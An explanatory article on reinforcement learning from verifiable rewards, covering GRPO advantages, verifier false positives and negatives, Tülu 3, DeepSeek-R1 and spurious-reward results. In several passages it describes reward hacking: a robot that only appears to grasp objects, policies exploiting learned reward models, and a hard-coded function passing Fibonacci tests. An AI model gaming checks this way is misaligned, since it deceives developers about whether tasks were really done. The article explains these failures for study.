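# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards: training data that a program can check

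## How checked rewards and human preference labels train a language model

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. The model writes an answer, an automatic check accepts or rejects it, and the training algorithm makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The method suits tasks such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming problems that come with tests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that applies to more tasks, bases its reward on the judgments of people who compare answers and pick the better one. Developers of current reasoning models generally use both.

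The main difference between checked rewards and human preference labels is that a program checks whether an answer is correct, while a person reading quickly may prefer one that only looks correct. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. A model might write a clear, well-organised solution that wrongly counts 1 as a prime and arrives at 78. A hurried reader could easily prefer it to a terse, untidy solution that arrives at 77. A program that compares the last number with 77 would reject the well-organised solution.

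The better-looking answer is usually the right one, and RLHF depends on this. But training favours whatever earns reward, including answers that look better but are wrong. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a robot trained to grasp objects, with people judging its behaviour. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers addressed this particular case by adding visual cues to the scene.

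### Policy, rollout and reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. The probability that the policy π writes answer y when given task x is written π(y | x). The reward is a single number assigned to the rollout.

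In each training cycle, the policy produces rollouts, each rollout receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more probable. This doesn't require worked solutions. According to Lambert, ordinary training on written examples makes one or two passes over the data, while RLVR can make up to hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set.

### Reward from human comparisons

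RLHF begins with preference data, or records of which of two answers a person judged better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer, and the label records only that preference. The second answer was more accurate, but it was also longer and more polite, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led the person to choose it.

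Developers collect human preference labels in bulk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors produced the demonstrations and rankings for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

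Even so, people cannot read every answer that a policy writes during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second language model with an output layer that produces one number, the score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer 2.0 and the second 1.0. The difference d is 1.0, so the implied probability that a person prefers the first answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or about 73%. Equal scores imply 50%, and a difference of 3 implies 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

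The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 73%. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. A score of 2.0 predicts how an answer would fare against others, but carries no information about whether the answer is true, or even good.

With the reward model in place, the policy trains on this objective:

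maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over the tasks and over the policy's answers to them. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model, π_ref. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. If training has made an answer four times as probable, that answer contributes log 4, or about 1.39, to the average. The constant β scales the penalty, so at β = 0.05 the answer loses about 0.07 of its reward.

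The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. A policy that maximises r moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, which may be of a kind that was rare in the preference data. Liu and colleagues give repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated text as typical results. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the check instead of doing the task.

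### Reward from a verifier

RLVR keeps the objective and replaces the reward model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced it under that name as the last training stage of an open family of models. The replacement is a verifier, a program (sometimes a model) that takes a task and an answer and returns a reward. In the simplest form V(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not, and the policy trains on:

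maximise E[ V(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each reward is either 0 or 1, so the average reward is the proportion of the policy's answers that the verifier accepts. Apart from the penalty, RLVR raises this proportion. The average reward is easier to interpret than an average preference score. If the verifier is sound, an average of 0.25 means that a quarter of the policy's answers are correct.

Different tasks need different verifiers. For the sum of primes, the verifier needs a reference answer, the stored 77. The policy learns to put its result in a marked box, and a short pattern-matching rule extracts the box's contents for the verifier to compare with 77. The working before the box has no effect on the reward. For a program, the verifier runs tests. Lambert's example is a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, with tests that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for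 n = 10. Stricter verifiers check a proof or a program against a specification, a formal statement of what it must establish. The least strict checks are for tasks with only a rubric, a written list of criteria. A model usually grades the answer against the rubric, so the reward again depends a good deal on judgement.

The variety of checks explains the name. According to Lambert, the *Tülu 3* team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That fits arithmetic, where one stored answer settles the matter. It fits code less well, since a set of tests can accept many different correct programs, including some that nobody has written down. The team settled on "verifiable". (The phrase "verifiable reinforcement learning" has also had an unrelated meaning: Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used it for policies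 whose behaviour one can formally verify, such as a decision tree that provably never loses a toy version of Pong.)

RLHF and RLVR are difficult for different reasons. Liu and colleagues describe the hard part of RLHF as estimating a hidden reward from noisy labels by people who disagree. In RLVR the reward is much less noisy, but successes may be rare, and the policy has to produce some before it can learn from them. A verifier also measures only a narrow kind of quality. The check on the sum of primes doesn't measure tone, safety or whether a pupil could follow the explanation, which is a good reason to keep RLHF for those.

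### One training step with eight rollouts

A reward of 1 or 0 does not by itself determine how to change the model. If a policy already solves a problem nine times in ten, another success is hardly news, while a success on a problem it nearly always fails deserves attention. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the standard algorithm for RLVR, handles this by scoring each rollout against the other rollouts on the same task. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model still supplied the rewards, and it works in the same way with a verifier. Each rollout receives an advantage:

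advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy attempts the sum of primes eight times and two of the attempts end in 77. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 2/8 = 0.25.
- The two correct rollouts lie 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones 0.25 below it.
- The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.
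- Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73.
- Each wrong rollout gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

The advantages add up to zero, apart from rounding. GRPO assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in it, then adjusts the parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits the size of the change in any single step. Because every token in a rollout has the same advantage, GRPO also credits a false start at the beginning of a correct attempt.

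Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance gets advantages of +1.62 and −0.54 from the same rewards. *OR Else* (2026) lists the convention for the standard deviation among the things that affect the estimate. The scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantages. They are the same if a verifier gives 10 for a correct answer, or if it gives +1 and −1.

For rewards of this kind, the advantage of a correct rollout is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. With two correct out of eight, it is √3, the 1.73 above. With one correct it rises to 2.65, and with seven it falls to 0.38, so rare successes get the most weight. That is sensible if the success came from sound reasoning, but the algorithm gives a lucky answer the same large weight, which *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) identifies as a weakness of the method.

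### Why the tasks must suit the policy

If all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean (1 or 0), so the standard deviation is zero. The algorithm then sets every advantage to zero, and the eight rollouts take compute to generate but contribute nothing to training. Only the drift penalty still acts on the model.

Bay and Yearick (2026) proved a more general version in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With k correct rollouts out of G, the GRPO update on a task equals the standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G, multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the correct rollouts and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. This result applies to the first step on fresh rollouts, before the cap and the drift penalty take effect. For groups of eight, the multiplier is 0.33 with one success, 0.43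 with two and 0.50 with four. It is largest when the group is evenly split, even though a correct rollout gets the most individual weight when it is the only one.

How often does a group come out unanimous? If the policy solves a task with probability p, the chance is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight:

| Policy's solve rate on the task | Chance that all eight rollouts get the same reward |
|---|---|
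| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |

The related quantity pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. At a solve rate of 25%, pass@8 is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. However good the verifier, a task is nearly useless for training with groups of eight if the policy's pass@8 is close to zero or if the policy always solves it. *DRIFT* (2026) gives 20% to 80% as the convenient range of solve rates, within which at least 83.2% of groups contain both a success and a failure.

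Real collections include many problems well outside that range. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with public solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17% but require eight times as many attempts per problem. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on all 64 recorded attempts and never solved another 4.0%. Larger groups would not help with these problems if the recorded rates are the true ones. A stronger model would find more of the problems too easy and fewer too hard.

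As the policy improves during a training run, it begins to always solve problems that it once solved only some of the time, and those problems stop providing a learning signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong and samples more groups until it has enough mixed ones. This method was the fastest in a simulation by Bay and Yearick, but it needed 3.5 times as much sampling. The speeds may not carry over to real models, because each task in the simulation has its own parameter and progress on one task cannot help with another. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes a limit that does apply to real models, which is that no method of choosing tasks can produce a learning signal from one that the policy never solves.

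### Training on filtered answers instead

A simpler way to use a verifier is to sample many answers, keep those it accepts, and train the model to imitate them as if a person had written them. This method, called rejection sampling fine-tuning, is easy to confuse with RLVR because it uses the same tasks and checks. STaR, a method from 2022, worked in much the same way.

Of the eight rollouts, filtering keeps the two correct ones, weights them equally and discards the other six. GRPO also trains on the six incorrect ones, making them less likely. If all eight were correct, filtering would train on all of them and GRPO on none. Filtering also usually takes all its answers from the starting model, so the data stay the same while the policy changes.

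*DeepSeekMath* compares the methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Filtering fresh answers from the current policy did about as well as filtering answers from the starting model early in training, and clearly better later on. GRPO did better than both. These results are decent evidence for using fresh answers, but weaker evidence for penalising wrong ones, because the GRPO runs also used a different source of reward. Their rewards came from a learned reward model, while the filtering runs used a plain rule about correctness.

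### When the verifier is wrong

So far we have assumed that the verifier is always right. The true reward is the one a faultless verifier would give. A real verifier can instead accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative.

False negatives often come from formatting. If the reference answer is 0.5 and the policy writes 1/2, a verifier that compares characters rejects a correct answer. If this happens to one of the two correct rollouts in the group of eight, the other now gets an advantage of +2.65. The rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six incorrect rollouts, so the update makes a correct solution less likely.

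The Fibonacci tests described earlier can give a false positive. A function that returns n when n is below 2, and 55 for every other number, passes all three tests and earns full reward, though it is useless as a Fibonacci function. If one of the six wrong rollouts in a group of eight used such a trick, three rollouts would have a reward of 1, and each of them, including the one with the trick, would get +1.29.

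An exploitable false positive is a wrong answer that the policy can learn to get past the verifier with a trick that works every time. Each success makes the policy more likely to use the trick again, so a flaw that affects one answer in a thousand at the start of training can eventually affect most of them. A verifier that occasionally accepted wrong answers at random would give the policy no such pattern to learn. Whether the errors are exploitable therefore matters more for training than the error rate alone.

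A verifier that checks only final answers does not detect errors in the working. For example, an attempt at the sum of primes might leave out 7, add 17 and 19 to get 43 instead of 36, and still reach 77. The verifier correctly accepts the final answer, so the flawed working gets the same +1.73 as sound working.

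## Mathematics problems with known answers: Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1 and what their gains show

Mathematics suits RLVR because exams, textbooks and competitions have produced many thousands of problems with short, settled answers. Checkers that compare the policy's answer with a stored one rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject correct ones fairly often, mostly because the notation differs.

The recipes for Tülu 3 (November 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made the method popular. Both raised mathematics scores, but later experiments raised doubts about how much of such gains comes from checking the answers.

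### From a problem to a reward

Lambert and colleagues took the mathematics problems for *Tülu 3* from two public training sets, using 7,473 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 7,500 competition problems from MATH. The Chinese company DeepSeek gathered 26,000 questions for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). They range from regional contests to international olympiads, and each has a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

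DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards unanimous groups, uses 17,000 training problems with whole-number answers, which are very easy to compare, but this restriction narrows what the policy practises. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, found that a model trained on these problems did no better than its starting model on Minerva, a test with many physics questions and free-form answers. They attribute this to the mismatch between training and test.

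Collections that draw on the same contests overlap. A repeated problem counts twice in training, and a problem that also appears in a test inflates the score. Lambert and colleagues counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token runs that it shared with a single training item. They treated a dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any test. They dropped some contaminated datasets entirely and removed only the matching items from others, including 11.3% of the items in NuminaMath-TIR, a set of competition problems.

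Matching short runs of tokens catches a problem in which only the numbers have changed, but it can miss a paraphrase. The team also tried comparing questions by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. This kind of filter covers only the data that developers add after pretraining, so it can't remove test questions that were already in the web text used to pretrain the base model.

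A problem also has to suit the model, since one that the model always or never solves gives no training signal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, therefore treat difficulty as a relation between a problem, a model and a way of sampling answers. A label such as "medium" is of little use if it is based on another model's solve rate. The developers of Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, estimated difficulty for the model variants involved.

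Next, the verifier has to find the answer. For GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues take the last number in the text, which works only if the answer comes last. If the policy ends with "so she has 18 eggs left after 3 days", the verifier extracts 3 and rejects a correct answer. Answers in MATH can be fractions or formulas, so the team wrote a more forgiving rule that looks in three places: after a fixed closing phrase, inside the last marked answer, and between the last two dollar signs, which enclose formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX. This rule sometimes raised the same model's reported score by up to 10 points compared with looking for the closing phrase alone.

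The last step is to test whether two answers are equivalent. Take again the reference answer 0.5 and the policy's answer 1/2. The outcome depends on the kind of comparison:

- A string comparison rejects 1/2 because the characters differ.
- A numeric comparison converts both answers to decimals and accepts them if they differ by less than some tolerance. It accepts 1/2, but someone has to decide whether 0.33 is close enough to 1/3.
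- A symbolic comparison parses both answers as algebra and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero. It accepts 1/2, and it also recognises x² + 3x − 2 when the policy has written the terms in another order.

For one of their tests, Lambert and colleagues first compare the two answers as strings, then parse both with SymPy, a free algebra library. DeepSeek used the same library when selecting correct solutions for its early training data.

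Accepting more notations can let wrong answers through. If the task is to write 0.5 as a fraction, a policy that answers 0.5 hasn't converted it, but a numeric or symbolic comparison with 1/2 still accepts the answer. Numeric tolerances can also let wrong answers through. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have exactly this effect.

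### How often the check errs

A checker's precision is the proportion of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the proportion of correct answers that it accepts. According to Gupta and Joshi, Huang and colleagues measured a precision of at least 0.99 for rule-based mathematics checkers, with average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. So at most 1% of accepted answers were wrong, but the checkers rejected an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, meaning that 42% to 65% of correct answers were rejected.

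The survey also reports that the *TinyV* project audited 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. This figure is compatible with those from Huang and colleagues. It looks much worse because it is a share of rejected answers, whereas recall is a share of correct ones. Suppose a policy gets 80 of 100 attempts right and the checker has a recall of 0.86. The checker rejects the 20 wrong answers and about 11 correct ones, so about 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

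A checker's configuration strongly affects which correct answers it accepts. According to the survey, Xin rewrote reference answers in ways certified as mathematically equivalent and tested four checker configurations on them. The most permissive accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on input that it was supposed to handle. These rates measure how many notations a checker can handle. A policy that always writes its answers in the same plain notation would cause fewer errors.

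Reference answers are another source of error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers collected a model's apparent mistakes to build a set of wrong answers, but 16.4% of them were correct. Either the reference answer was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

A policy can adapt to some false negatives by learning the notation that the checker accepts, but the errors tend to cluster on particular problems. If all eight rollouts write 1/2 and the checker accepts only 0.5, all eight get zero, and the problem provides no signal even though the policy solved it every time. *TinyV* repaired false negatives during training and reached a final score of 54.46, against 51.82 without the repair. This loss is noticeable but small compared with the gains that developers report from RLVR as a whole.

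### Tülu 3, November 2024

Tülu 3 is a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with its data and code. Training had three stages. The models first learned to imitate written examples, then learned from preference pairs through direct preference optimization, which does not need a separate reward model. The final stage was RLVR, with about 30,000 prompts.

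Half of those prompts were ordinary instructions with a format requirement attached, rather than mathematics problems. Lambert and colleagues took the instructions from an earlier dataset and added requirements such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs", which produced 14,973 prompts. The requirements follow 25 types defined by IFEval, a test of how precisely models follow instructions, and each type has its own small checking function. These functions check only whether the answer meets the requirement, so three paragraphs of nonsense would pass. The team saw policies overoptimise for these requirements.

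A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and a wrong one 0. An answer that ran into the length limit without finishing lost 10 points. The team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, which needs an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect. The results, in per cent, before and after the RLVR stage were:

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
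|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

The largest model gained 7.4 points on MATH, but only 3.9 points relative to its score before the preference stage, which had lowered it from 63.4 to 59.9. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model are also slightly inflated, because the team saved the model at intervals and kept a version that did well on MATH and IFEval. The effects on tests outside the training targets were mixed. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

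To find out whether the skills carried over, the team wrote a second instruction test with 52 new requirements, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.3% on this test, compared with 82.4% on IFEval. The new requirements may be harder, but RLVR added only 0.4 points to the score, which suggests that the model had mostly learned the 25 types of requirement it practised. Mathematical skills carried over somewhat better. On a separate test from DeepMind, the same model's score rose from 33.0% to 35.4%.

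### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

DeepSeek relied on checked rewards much more heavily than Tülu 3 did. The paper *DeepSeek-R1*, first released in January 2025, presented two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first training on worked solutions. DeepSeek-R1 added several other training stages to produce a model people would want to use.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Zero with two simple rule-based rewards of equal weight, as described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the later version in *Nature*. The accuracy reward required the answer to match the reference in mathematics, or the code to pass tests in programming. The format reward required the policy to put its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer, but neither reward was based on the quality of that reasoning.

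Besides mathematics and code, the data included 15,000 logic problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to compare, but a correct one is weaker evidence that the policy solved the problem, because picking an option at random earns full reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that policies learn to exploit such models during long training, and because retraining the reward model to keep up takes a lot of compute. Their later training stages provide some support for the first reason. To make DeepSeek-R1 helpful in general conversation, they used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged. They used this preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer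 use could lead to reward hacking.

In the main result, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. The solutions became much longer, up to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly went back over its steps and tried alternatives. However, its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

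The training stages of DeepSeek-R1 help separate the effects of each kind of reward. A version trained on a few thousand readable solutions scored 59.0% on AIME, and reinforcement learning with mostly rule-based rewards raised this to 74.0%. The same stage raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat answers, only from 50.1% to 55.8%. The final stage, which added the preference reward, raised AlpacaEval from 62.1% to 87.6% but AIME only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

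According to the supplement, the base model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected among them, so the model did not learn to reason from rewards alone.

### What later recipes changed

Both recipes are now out of date, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones they produced. Later open recipes still check answers with a program but have changed much of the rest of the training. In June 2026, Li and colleagues found that reports on Qwen3, Magistral, Phi-4-reasoning and several other models had elements in common, including training on long worked solutions, often from a stronger model, and RLVR with GRPO or a similar algorithm. Lambert and colleagues had used PPO on the full GSM8K and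 MATH training sets, whereas later developers are more likely to select problems by how often their own model solves them.

Some systems, such as Qwen3-Coder, have also moved beyond single answers to train on long sequences of actions with software tools, where the verifier checks the result of the whole sequence. Li and colleagues warn that reports tend to be more open about the algorithm than about the data. Two teams can both use GRPO with different problems, worked solutions and checkers, so it is difficult to attribute a higher score to any one of these.

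### Gains from random rewards

If checked answers produce the improvement, rewards that ignore the answer should produce none. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several different rewards and measured the change on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH test:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
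|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. This is puzzling because a random reward doesn't favour any kind of answer, so its average effect on the policy should be close to zero. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, so the cause is probably something about Qwen.

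Shao and colleagues suggest that training amplified a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, without running it, and tends to be right more often when it does. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with rewards unrelated to correctness. GRPO's cap on the size of each update could explain how random rewards can strengthen a habit. If the cap stops a token's probability from rising above 1.2 times its old value, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Random updates can therefore make common tokens more common, while the cap holds rare ones back. This could improve Qwen2.5-Math's results because its common habits happened to be good ones.

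Another possibility is that the model could already solve many of the problems but lost marks for how it presented its answers. Two results support this. Rewarding the model for using the box, whatever it contained, raised the score by 13.8 points (bottom row of the table), and Lambert and colleagues saw a 10-point difference between two ways of extracting answers. But presentation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because rewards for correct answers raised the score by more than twice as much.

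One possible explanation for the gains is that the test questions were in the model's pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, but for none of those on a test released after the model. The researchers then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in its pretraining data, and found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

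These explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the gain. The contamination result seems the most important in practice, because it undermines many papers that rely on Qwen models and MATH-500. It also suggests a better test, with new problems and a control group that gets random rewards. The check clearly mattered on the new arithmetic problems and in at least one other experiment. Gupta and Joshi report that a general-purpose Qwen model learned nothing when researchers flipped the rewards for half of the questions.

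It is unclear how far these doubts extend to Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1, neither of which used a Qwen base model. Lambert and colleagues removed test questions from their own training data but could not remove them from Llama's pretraining data. The 2024 AIME papers were public before DeepSeek released its base model that December, so its pretraining data could have included them. DeepSeek reports that it filtered test questions out of that data, and a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% would be hard to explain by memorization alone. But neither team trained a version with random rewards, so the share of the gain that depends on correct checking is unknown.

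### The majority answer as the key

Rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority answer produced nearly the same gains as rewarding correct ones. Researchers have turned this into a method for problems with no reference answer, and TTRL (2025) is the best-known version. The policy attempts a problem many times, the most common answer becomes the answer key, and every attempt that matches it earns the reward.

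This can work because the majority answer is often right when a single attempt is wrong. R1-Zero, for example, scored 77.9% with a single answer and 86.7% with the most common of 16 answers. Training on the majority answer moves the accuracy of single attempts toward that of the majority.

The reward now measures agreement among rollouts, and the majority answer can be wrong. In the earlier example, the sum of all primes below 20, the vote supplies the right key if five of eight rollouts arrive at 77. But if five count 1 as a prime and arrive at 78, those five earn the reward, and the three correct rollouts become less likely. With enough repetition, the policy always answers 78. Learning then stops because every group is unanimous. The average reward is 1, the maximum, so a developer who watches only the reward would not notice the error.

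The vote also depends on the equivalence check. Suppose the correct answer is one half and eight rollouts end in 1/2, 1/2, 0.5, 0.5, 50%, 2, 2 and 2. Five of the eight are correct, but a checker that compares strings counts them as three different answers, so 2 gets the most votes and becomes the answer key.

Li and colleagues note that a model's own labels can become less accurate as the problems get harder. This limits the method where it would be most useful, since hard problems are the ones without reference answers. The 27.1-point gain is poor evidence that the method overcomes this limit, because random rewards also raised the same model's score on the same test.

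### New ability or better odds

Even if the checks work and the scores are sound, RLVR may teach a model nothing new and only make it more reliable at producing solutions it would otherwise have found occasionally. Researchers have tried to settle this question using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

Two invented models show why the choice of k matters. On each attempt, the base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem in a test. The trained model has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% and the trained model 54%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model reaches 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, and the trained model reaches only 60%.

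Yue, Chen and colleagues found this crossing in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. The researchers concluded that the base model could already produce the correct solutions, and that RLVR made those solutions more likely while reducing the range of problems the model could solve. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar pattern in 2024.

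Wen and colleagues object that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@1,024 on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the problems.

They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before it, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on the DAPO problems. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K in the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was smaller on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another competition test, because the base model could solve most of those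 problems with correct reasoning given enough attempts.

The weak point is how Wen and colleagues graded the reasoning. They used a model with 8 billion parameters, which evaluated each solution several times. They checked by hand cases in which it had rejected the reasoning behind all of the base model's correct answers, and they agreed with the rejections. But the grader was derived from DeepSeek-R1 and could accept solutions more readily when they are in the long, explicit style that RLVR encourages. Yue and colleagues also considered whether the base models were guessing. They read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. So guessing explains part of the crossing, but it is unclear how much.

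Programming provides a cleaner comparison because a program that passes a set of tests is much harder to guess than the answer to a mathematics problem. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a model trained with RLVR, with its starting model on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. The trained model stayed ahead on most versions, even with many attempts. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1, also stayed ahead of the starting model on the version they examined in detail, but only on medium and hard problems. These results are the best evidence so far that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the result may not hold for a model fresh from pretraining.

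Wen and colleagues also explain that checking only the answer can improve the reasoning, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose half of the rollouts reason soundly and are right 90% of the time, while the other half reason unsoundly and are right 10% of the time. Half of all answers are then correct, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5. Sound rollouts get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +0.8, and unsound ones get −0.8. If the answers are so easy to guess that unsound reasoning succeeds 80% of the time, the same calculation gives only +0.14 and −0.14. Training still favors sound reasoning, but much more weakly, which is a reason to prefer problems with answers that are hard to guess.

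The argument depends on the policy already producing some sound reasoning, so it is consistent with either side of the dispute. No finite number of attempts can prove that the base model could never produce a solution, since the next attempt might have produced it. In practice the distinction often matters less than it seems, because a correct solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot recognise it among the others.

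## Tasks generated together with their verifiers: Reasoning Gym, ReSyn and UI-Mate

A program that generates new problems avoids much of the overlap with test sets and many of the wrong answers found in existing collections. It can produce each question together with its answer, or with a checker for any answer, so nobody has to label the data. It can also keep generating problems throughout training, at a difficulty that suits the policy. But a mistake in the program can affect every problem it generates.

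### One Countdown task, step by step

Countdown is a number puzzle named after a British television game show. The solver gets a few numbers and a target, and has to reach the target with ordinary arithmetic. In the version here, the solver must use each number exactly once. A generator can make such a task in five steps:

1. Draw the parameters. A random-number generator picks 3, 7 and 25. It starts from a fixed seed, so anyone who uses the same seed gets the same task.
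2. Plant a solution. The program joins the numbers with random operations, for example 25 × 3 − 7, and evaluates the result, which is 68. This guarantees that the puzzle has a solution.
3. Write the question. A template turns the numbers into a sentence: "Using 3, 7 and 25 once each, write an expression equal to 68."
4. Write the verifier. One function, written once, checks the answers to every Countdown task.
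5. Set the difficulty. The programmer chooses how many numbers to draw and how large they can be.

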